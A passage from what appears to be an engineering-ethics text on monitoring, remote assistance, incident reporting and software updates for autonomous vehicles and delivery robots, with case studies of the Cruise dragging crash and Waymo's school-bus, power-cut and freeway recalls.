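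Engineers should also count inputs unlike the training data and departures from the operational design domain. Roadworks can take a device outside its domain even on a road it has mapped. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. Waymo said the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

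Near misses are useful because they are much more common than collisions. A robot that keeps stopping a few centimetres from cyclists has a problem that doesn't show up in its accident record. But a count of near misses, like recordings triggered by hard braking, leaves out anyone the robot never detected.

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has to act on the results. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that the proposed tools often detect or document one part of the process, but rarely connect a warning in service to a person who is accountable for it. Few of the tools had been tested realistically. The review covers machine learning in general, and its two screeners often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so it gives only a rough picture of the field. Still, the manufacturer can address the problem at little cost by giving every warning a named owner,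 a deadline and a level at which the fleet must slow down or stop.

### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. The simplest kind compares a reading with a fixed limit, like the 200-millisecond rule for the delivery robot's motors. Others compare two sources. If the lidar measures something solid where the detector reports an empty pavement, at least one of them is wrong. A satellite position can show that the robot has left its permitted streets, and an anomaly detector like SMIRK's can flag an unfamiliar object.

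A single odd reading is often noise, so many monitors wait for several in a row. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But successive images are nearly identical, so the true chance is much higher. At ten images a second, waiting for two more images adds 0.2 seconds, in which the delivery robot travels another 60 centimetres at top speed.

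Once the monitor has confirmed a fault, the right response depends on what still works. The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, ranked faults in five "degraded states", which appear in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs a service | Carries on until the end of the shift |
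| 2 | Part of a safety system, but tolerably | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | Something that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over, parks and turns on its hazard lights |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Uses the backup to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

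The scale is sensible, but it ranks only the car's remaining ability to drive and does not account for what is around or under the car. Pulling over is a good response to a failing sensor, but it could seriously injure a person trapped under the car.

### Why most alarms are false

Real hazards are rare, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet drives 1,000,000 km a day and meets 10 real hazards. The monitor catches 9 of them and gives one false alarm per 1,000 km, which sounds impressive. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are real is

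9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, 1,009 alarms take about 34 hours of work a day, or just over four eight-hour shifts without a break. The company could afford that, but keeping the reviewers attentive is harder. Someone who checks 240 alarms in a shift will see about two real ones, so they would be right 99% of the time if they dismissed every alarm unread. The NTSB noted after the Tempe crash that people get worse at spotting failures as failures get rarer.

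The company can raise the threshold so that the monitor needs stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts false alarms to one per 10,000 km but catches only 7 of the 10 hazards. Then 7 alarms in 107 are real, about 6.5%, and the staff have a tenth of the work, but the monitor misses two more hazards a day, or 730 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed hazard does to people, so it is a safety decision, and an engineer should not make it alone in response to help desk complaints.

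It is often better to separate the device's response from the human's. The robot can slow down at every alarm, because slowing down for nothing does little harm in most places. A second check then filters which alarms reach a person. If that check passes 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, staff receive about 8 real alarms and 20 false ones a day. Hard braking needs a stricter threshold than slowing down, since braking hard for no reason can cause a crash.

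All of this assumes that the company knows the monitor catches 9 hazards in 10. A missed hazard raises no alarm, and random checks will hardly ever find one, because 1,000 km of recordings contain an average of 0.01 hazards. Engineers have to find missed hazards by staging tests, reviewing complaints from the public, and rerunning recordings through a larger model that is too slow to use on the robot.

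### Remote assistance as a design choice

Engineers decide when a device asks a remote assistant for help, what it asks and what it does until the answer comes.

A remote assistant can quickly answer a narrow question, such as whether a traffic light is out, but the question leaves out anything the device has failed to detect. The assistant should therefore see the surroundings as well as the object, and should be able to reply "I can't tell". Assistants can still make mistakes, as one did about a school bus in January 2026. Cameras also have blind spots, so an assistant may be unable to see the ground under the vehicle, and compressed video loses detail.

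A remote operator can help a robot find its way around a building site but responds too slowly to be relied on for emergency braking. Although the video arrives in a fraction of a second, an operator who was looking at another vehicle may need many seconds to understand the scene. The device must therefore be safe while it waits, and it needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers.

Companies can save money by sharing a few assistants among many vehicles, as long as the vehicles ask for help at different times. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis share ten assistants, who each need 30 seconds per question (the figures are invented). Together the assistants can answer 20 questions a minute. If each car asks once every two hours on an ordinary day, they receive about eight questions a minute, and hardly any car has to wait.

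Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 20 questions a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40. At any moment, about 800 of the 1,000 cars are stopped in the road. To prevent this, the company would need 50 assistants, or cars that ask a fifth as often.

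### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

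Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request human confirmation of their choice, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up. In some cases, the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company paused the service, had the cars pull over, and returned them to its depots in batches.

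City officials described worse effects. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, testified that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll also said that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, Futurism reported.

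The two accounts are consistent, because Waymo's describes the average car, which coped, and the city's the few that stopped in the worst places. Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. That points to a design fault that any operator can check for, since routine questions from cars should never be able to delay a call from a fire engine.

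The deeper mistake was to assume that cars would need help independently. Each check made one car a little safer, but so many cars making the same checks helped to block the city. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. More assistants would not help a car that has no connection, and after an earthquake, hundreds of cars could be in that position.

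Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. That change was specific to power cuts, and on 4 July 2026 dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An engineer who designs a way for cars to request help should work out how many requests the whole fleet could send in a bad hour, and tell whoever sets the staffing. The company then has to hire enough staff, shrink the fleet or make the cars need less help.

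### Duties to record and report

In countries that apply the UN rules on automated driving, manufacturers are legally required to keep monitoring their vehicles after launch and to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data about how the automated driving performed. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the purpose as a feedback loop that could let regulators learn from one company's problem before another company repeats it.

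The United States already has a crash-reporting order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver aid that steers and controls speed together, was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The order runs until April 2028.

| Deadline | What the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after it learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or an airbag deployment; for automated driving systems, also a vehicle that needs towing |
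| The 15th of the next month | For automated driving systems, other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| The 15th of the next month | Important new facts about a crash from the five-day group |

A company counts as having learned of a crash even if its only source is an unverified news story. It must also report a crash that its vehicle allegedly contributed to without touching anything, for instance by braking suddenly. The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

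Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though the agency often took several days to follow up. It adds that most companies contact the agency directly after a notable crash anyway.

The order has gaps. It covers only incidents with a physical impact, so companies do not have to report a near miss or a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has served with it, and its definition of a motor vehicle probably leaves out sidewalk robots. It places no duty on individual engineers. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address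 Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also working on safety requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road. Security flaws have separate reporting rules.

Different authorities may also hold different parts of the record. In *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency*, Koopman (2023) found 39 Cruise crashes from July and August 2023 in NHTSA's database, but only 8 of them in California's. The missing crashes included a collision with a fire engine that seriously injured a passenger. Cruise may not have broken any rule, because California required crash reports for cars on "testing" permits but not for those in commercial "deployment".

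### The Cruise crash

At about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan and a driverless Cruise car set off side by side from a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the Cruise car's path and later drove away. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed what followed.

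| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.8 | It stops, with her underneath, and then moves off again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
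| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman. The software had predicted where she and the Nissan would each go, but had not considered that they might collide. Koopman argues that the car should have slowed down as soon as a pedestrian was about to be hit in the next lane, because nobody can predict what happens after that. Exponent thought that even reacting to the Nissan's impact might not have prevented the second collision. But by Exponent's own figures, the car could have stopped in time if it had braked within about two seconds of that impact.

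The car's next actions are much harder to defend. The software had lost track of the woman's true position, so it classified the collision as an impact on the car's side. After a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. After a side impact, it was designed to clear the traffic by pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) to find a better place.

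A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them, and no part of the system recognised that a person was under the car. The car stopped because her body obstructed the left rear wheel, making it turn at a different rate from the others, and a monitor classed this as a mechanical fault.

Remote assistance could not have saved the woman from the dragging, which was over within about seven seconds. One assistant later recalled seeing the car already pulling over. Remote assistance might have brought help sooner, but according to news reports that Koopman cites, a passer-by, not Cruise, called the emergency services.

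Engineers could easily have foreseen that a car might hit a person and fail to detect where that person was. A rule that keeps the car still in that case until somebody has checked can be written without machine learning. Exponent compared the car with a human driver, who would have known that the car had hit something and would have looked before driving on.

### What Cruise told the regulators

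The failure to disclose began with a technical delay. The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2.14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert staff until 6.28, after it had processed all the car's other data. By then the company had spent the night correcting news reports that blamed its car for the first collision. During the morning more than 100 employees learned of the dragging, and engineers described it in the company's incident channel.

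Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging when the company met NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office that day. Staff had planned to play the full video and answer questions. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM, connection problems probably disrupted the video in three meetings. In the NHTSA meeting, the presenter also paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed. NHTSA received a copy within hours. The DMV maintained that it had seen only part of the video. All but one of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting disagreed, and a search of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. The city's police, fire and transport agencies saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise the same day.

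The written reports were worse, because a bad connection cannot explain what they left out. On its form, NHTSA asked for details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report, and the managers who approved the report did not add the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in its 30-day report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for it. NHTSA now allows five days for the first report, which gives a company more time to gather facts, but Cruise still left out the dragging after ten. A direct call to the agency is not much of a safeguard either, since Cruise made one within hours.

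Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership at Cruise, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and what the firm called a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. The firm did not find that staff had set out to mislead anyone. There is good reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because the firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators.

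On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the cars and misrepresentation. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the explanation that staff were honest and had a bad internet connection.

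Cruise made all three payments, about $2.1 million in total, because of what it reported or left out. The engineering fault led to a recall but no fine. The engineers who had described the dragging overnight had already done much of what a professional code requires, but Cruise had no step in which one of them read the report before it went to the regulator.

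## Updating software in devices already in use

After the San Francisco crash, Cruise updated the software in 950 cars over the air. Thirty years ago, that repair would have required 950 visits to a workshop. But an over-the-air update can put a new fault into every device in a fleet within days, and engineers may miss the fault because the fleet's average performance has improved.

### Better on average, worse for some people

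Suppose a delivery robot's old pedestrian detector is right in 95% of 10,000 test encounters, and a new version is right in 96%. The new version may have done more than remove 100 errors. The results could look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The new detector corrects 300 of the old version's errors but makes 200 new ones in situations that the old version handled correctly. These new errors, which researchers call "negative flips", occur in 2% of all encounters and make up half of the new detector's 400 errors. Retraining adjusts many of the model's parameters together, so an adjustment that improves the detection of scooters may cause errors elsewhere.

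If the new errors are spread evenly across everyone, the public is slightly safer. But suppose 300 of the encounters involve wheelchair users, and the old version was right in 285 of them. If 100 of the new errors and none of the corrections involve wheelchair users, accuracy for them drops from 95% to 62%, while overall accuracy still rises to 96%.

Further testing of average performance would not reveal the problem. If the two versions were equally good, the 500 encounters on which they differ would split about evenly between corrections and new errors, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard error of √500, or about 22, whereas the actual gap is 100. The new detector is therefore almost certainly better overall, but releasing it could still be a mistake.

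A known weakness may also do less harm than a smaller unknown one, because engineers can work around it. For example, if the old detector is poor at recognising small children, they can make the route planner avoid a playground.

### Trying out an update

A regression test checks that new software still does what the old software did correctly. To test a detector, engineers keep a library of recorded encounters and run each new version on all of them. The pass criteria should cover individual cases as well as average performance. For example, the new version might have to detect every pedestrian within five metres whom the old version detected.

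Recordings show only what happened while the old version was driving. If the new version would have stopped two seconds earlier, the recording cannot show how the cyclist would have reacted, so engineers have to rebuild the encounter in a simulator. They should also withhold some recordings from the people who train the model. Otherwise the team may keep retraining until the model passes those recordings without driving any better on the street.

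In a silent trial, often called "shadow mode", the robot runs the new detector beside the old one, but only the old one affects how the robot moves. This tests the new version on real streets without putting anyone at risk. Staff can concentrate on the encounters where the versions disagree (500 of the 10,000 in the example), but they will then overlook the 200 that both versions get wrong. A silent trial also can't show how people respond to new behaviour, such as longer waits at the kerb.

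The next step is usually a staged release, in which a few robots get the update first. Starship's figures imply about 42 road crossings per robot per day. If engineers want to be 95% confident that the update causes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one crossing in 10,000, the 3/*n* rule requires 30,000 crossings without such a mistake. Twenty robots would need 36 days, and 200 robots less than four. The public is exposed to the same 30,000 crossings either way, but a bad fault that goes unnoticed for a day can do ten times as much damage with 200 robots.

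When an update fixes a dangerous fault, releasing it in stages leaves the fault in the robots still waiting for it. Engineers can shorten the stages or keep those robots off the street.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. A robot should switch versions only while parked, and the old version may no longer work with maps or cloud services that have changed since. Sometimes the old version is more dangerous than the new one, for instance because hackers know how to get into it. Before a team needs to roll back, it should rehearse the process and decide what will trigger it, such as a doubling in the rate of hard stops.

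### Experiments and consent

Experiments on part of a fleet can involve people who have not consented to them. For example, a company might have half its robots pass pedestrians at 60 centimetres and the other half at 40, to find out how much time the smaller gap saves. Customers may have agreed to such a test in the terms of service, but the company has no practical way to ask passers-by. In the United States, the federal rules on research with human subjects mostly cover research that the government funds or conducts, so a company can usually run such a test without an ethics committee's approval.

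When engineers don't know which version is safer, there is a good argument for these experiments, because giving every robot the new version would also expose everyone without consent, and the company would learn less. That argument doesn't justify the 40-centimetre experiment, because there is already reason to think that passing closer is more dangerous, especially for a blind pedestrian, and the company gets the benefit.

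The federal research rules offer a sensible model even where they do not apply. They let an ethics committee waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, would be impractical without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. A robot company could hold its own experiments to that standard, tell the city about them, and let someone outside the product team stop them.

### The school-bus fault

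A fault in Waymo's robotaxis shows how an update can make an old feature dangerous. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own account of the cause. The cars had long had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

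| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | The software is in broad use across the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drives on before the stop arm has folded back |
| 25 September | The first of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the cause and write a correction |
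| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 14 November | The last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

The engineers who changed the prediction method may never have worked on the feature for priority vehicles. But anyone who changes a prediction method has a duty to find out which behaviours depend on it and test them again, including those that have worked for years. A regression test that ended as soon as the car stopped for the bus would have missed this fault, because the error came afterwards.

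Waymo's monitoring worked fairly well, since it detected the 22 September event even though police had not issued a citation. The company then took 38 days to decide on a hotfix. A single event is weak evidence, and engineers needed some time to find the cause. But schoolchildren could have been hurt, which was a good reason to investigate the first event urgently instead of waiting for the rate to rise.

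The repair was much quicker. Waymo began installing the hotfix six days after the decision, without waiting for its analysis of how dangerous the fault was. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo might also have been able to return to the pre-August release, in which the two functions did not conflict, but the recall report does not mention that option.

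### What Waymo told the schools

By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the hotfix, because the staged release lasted 12 days, as the engineers would have known. Anyone who tells a school district that a fault is fixed should first check that every car has the update and that the update works.

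The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the times students board and leave its buses. NHTSA, which had been investigating since October, followed up with an email asking whether Waymo had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). CBT News reports in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* that Waymo refused to stop and did not explain why.

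A recall is the formal process by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and remedies it. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so it had no owners to notify and nothing left to install. An earlier recall came months after the repair. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 cars that might hit chains, gates and similar barriers, and NHTSA records that Waymo had repaired them all by 26 December 2024.

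Waymo has argued that recall procedures don't suit continuously improved software, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The paperwork did not delay either repair, and it gave the public an account of the cause and the dates, although the word "recall" is misleading when no car goes back to a workshop. A recall also obliges the manufacturer to send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Without a recall, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's word that a routine update had fixed the problem.

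### The wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the last car received the hotfix. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that was picking up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others drove past the bus in the next lane.

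The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

The hotfix addressed the car's reasoning about priority vehicles, but in this case the car had stopped correctly and then moved because of a human error. An update can therefore work exactly as its engineers intended and still leave the danger in place. The engineers had a duty to stop the cars from passing school buses that were loading, whatever the cause, so a review of the fault should have included the remote assistants.

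The question was also poorly designed. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean either that it was a delivery van or that its lights were off. A wrong "Yes" delays the car by a minute or so, but a wrong "No" may send it towards a child. Engineers could require two people to agree before the car moves, or keep it still whenever its own software detects an extended stop arm. It would be unfair to make the assistant in Michigan the moral crumple zone for a design that let one wrong answer set the car moving.

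### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

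The public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without the numbers, knowing that most came after the fix gives little information. The fault was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query came nearly a year after that. If both periods had seen the same number of incidents, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 80%. But if Waymo is right about citations, many of the later incidents may have happened in the first four months after the fix, which would make the original fix look less effective and later changes more effective.

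Engineers can avoid this kind of argument by deciding what would count as success before they release a fix. For school buses, a suitable measure would be illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus, counted separately for each cause. They also need to keep counting through a whole school year, because a fix will appear to work in the summer, when most schools are closed.

Waymo defends itself partly by citing its overall safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but differences this large are a strong reason not to take the whole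 fleet off the road, because many passengers would then travel with human drivers.

Average safety figures are a much weaker answer to the complaint about school buses. A fleet can be very safe on average and still have a fault that its maker ought to correct, as with the cars Koopman and Widen imagine, which roll through stop signs.

The company can also point out that none of the 12 bus passes linked to the fault caused a collision, and that the cars could still detect pedestrians and brake for them while driving past. But a child can step out from behind a bus so late that no sensor could detect them in time for the car to stop. Twelve passes without a collision are also too few to show that the risk was low, since by the same calculation as for road crossings, they are compatible with a collision rate as high as 22% of passes.

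Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January incident gives this some support, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers are a low standard here, though, and a software fault, unlike one driver's mistake, recurs in thousands of cars until somebody corrects it.

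### Narrowing the limits before a fix exists

In 2026 Waymo responded differently to several new faults, by restricting where and when its cars could drive while engineers worked on the software.

| Recall | Cars | Restriction | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Waymo refused to stop service during school pick-up and drop-off | In every car before the recall |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | On the day of the event that led to the recall | Still in development at the time of the recall |
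| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | In April, and again the day after seven more entries in May | In every car by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Over 4,400 | Across the country, after California had banned the cars from its freeways | Still in development at the time of the recall |

The flood case is the simplest. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its weather rules and maps to keep the fleet away from faster roads that might flood. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain to exclude the conditions they handled badly. Four days later, Waymo decided on a recall, although it had no permanent fix.

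The freeway problem was harder to fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, gave the cars better information about closures, and lifted the restriction. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of it, much as a sensible rule had overridden a more important one in the school bus case.

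Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time kept the restriction until engineers had looked for the underlying causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and reopened freeways from 25 June. But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and Wilkins reports that three cars entered a coned-off part of a freeway a few days later. California's DMV dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, so it is unclear whether these were the same cars.

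The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November. It found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The DMV also cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed the recall over closed lanes and a separate one over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

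The April restriction ended once Waymo had dealt with planned closures, but in May the cars got into the construction zone in a different way. Before reopening a service, engineers should test whether the dangerous outcome still occurs, not only whether they have removed the cause they found. The DMV's condition for reopening the freeways is closer to this standard because it requires proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, however they encounter them.

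### When to stop instead of waiting for a patch

When deciding whether to restrict a device until a patch is ready, a company does better to compare the expected harm from each day of use with the fault against the journeys and income lost with each day of restriction. The length of the wait, even if it is only days, often matters less than people think, because a longer wait increases both the harm and the losses.

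If one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus killed a child (nobody knows the true figure), the 12 passes that led to citations would represent an expected loss of about $158,000, at the US transport department's value of $13.2 million per death. Taking 3,067 cars off the road for two hours on each of about 35 school days would have cost about $4.3 million, at $20 per car per hour in lost fares. On these rough figures, a complete stop at those hours was out of proportion, but a restriction costing less than about 4% as much would have been worthwhile. Waymo might have achieved that by avoiding only the streets where buses were picking up or dropping off students.

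The true number of passes was probably higher than 12, since Austin's schools alone documented 19, and a higher number would justify a broader restriction. But some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses. If Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around buses, the restriction might have prevented little or no harm. Waymo could have made this case to the district with figures instead of declining without an explanation.

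In the first days after a fault appears, engineers usually don't know what causes it or how often it occurs. This favours restricting the service early, because a restriction, unlike an injury, can be reversed. It also favours a wide restriction at first, which engineers can narrow as they learn more. For example, if they know that a fault in self-driving cars occurs only on flooded roads with speed limits above 40 mph, they can keep the cars off those roads. If they know only that the cars sometimes enter freeway construction zones, they may have to keep them off all freeways.

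A restriction works only if the company can enforce it. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map, and floods are partly predictable from the weather. School buses move around, but their timetables don't change much. If a fault could appear on any street at any time, no restriction would avoid it, and if it could also kill someone, the company should stop the service. How it stops matters too, because a thousand robotaxis that halt where they are can block a city, as happened in San Francisco during the power cut.

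An engineer who finds a dangerous fault should tell the people who can restrict the fleet, propose a restriction, and say how sure she is that it would contain the danger. She rarely has the authority to impose it herself. The manufacturer has to make sure that somebody has that authority at all times, including weekends, and should agree in advance which events will trigger a restriction without a meeting. If the manufacturer fails to act, a regulator may restrict the fleet instead, as California's did.

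### When a change needs fresh approval

Waymo did not need federal approval to release the August 2025 software, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under type approval, which the EU uses, an update can make an approved car differ from the version the authority examined.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates for road vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system and has to renew the certificate at least every three years. It must know which software versions are in each vehicle, protect updates against tampering, tell the owner what an update changes, and make sure a failed installation leaves the vehicle either on the old version or in a safe state.

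For each update, the manufacturer must also assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved. A new map colour on the dashboard does not. If the change could affect the approval, for example by altering braking, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one.

The regulation's weakness is that the manufacturer makes the first assessment of a change. The team that changes a prediction method might see the change as a routine improvement, and nobody outside the company would ask how it affects the response to school buses. The regulation at least requires the company to record its reasoning, so an investigator can later check whether anyone considered the effects on other functions.

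In 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve some changes to a device in advance. When a manufacturer applies for permission to sell an AI device, it can include a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks the changes could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

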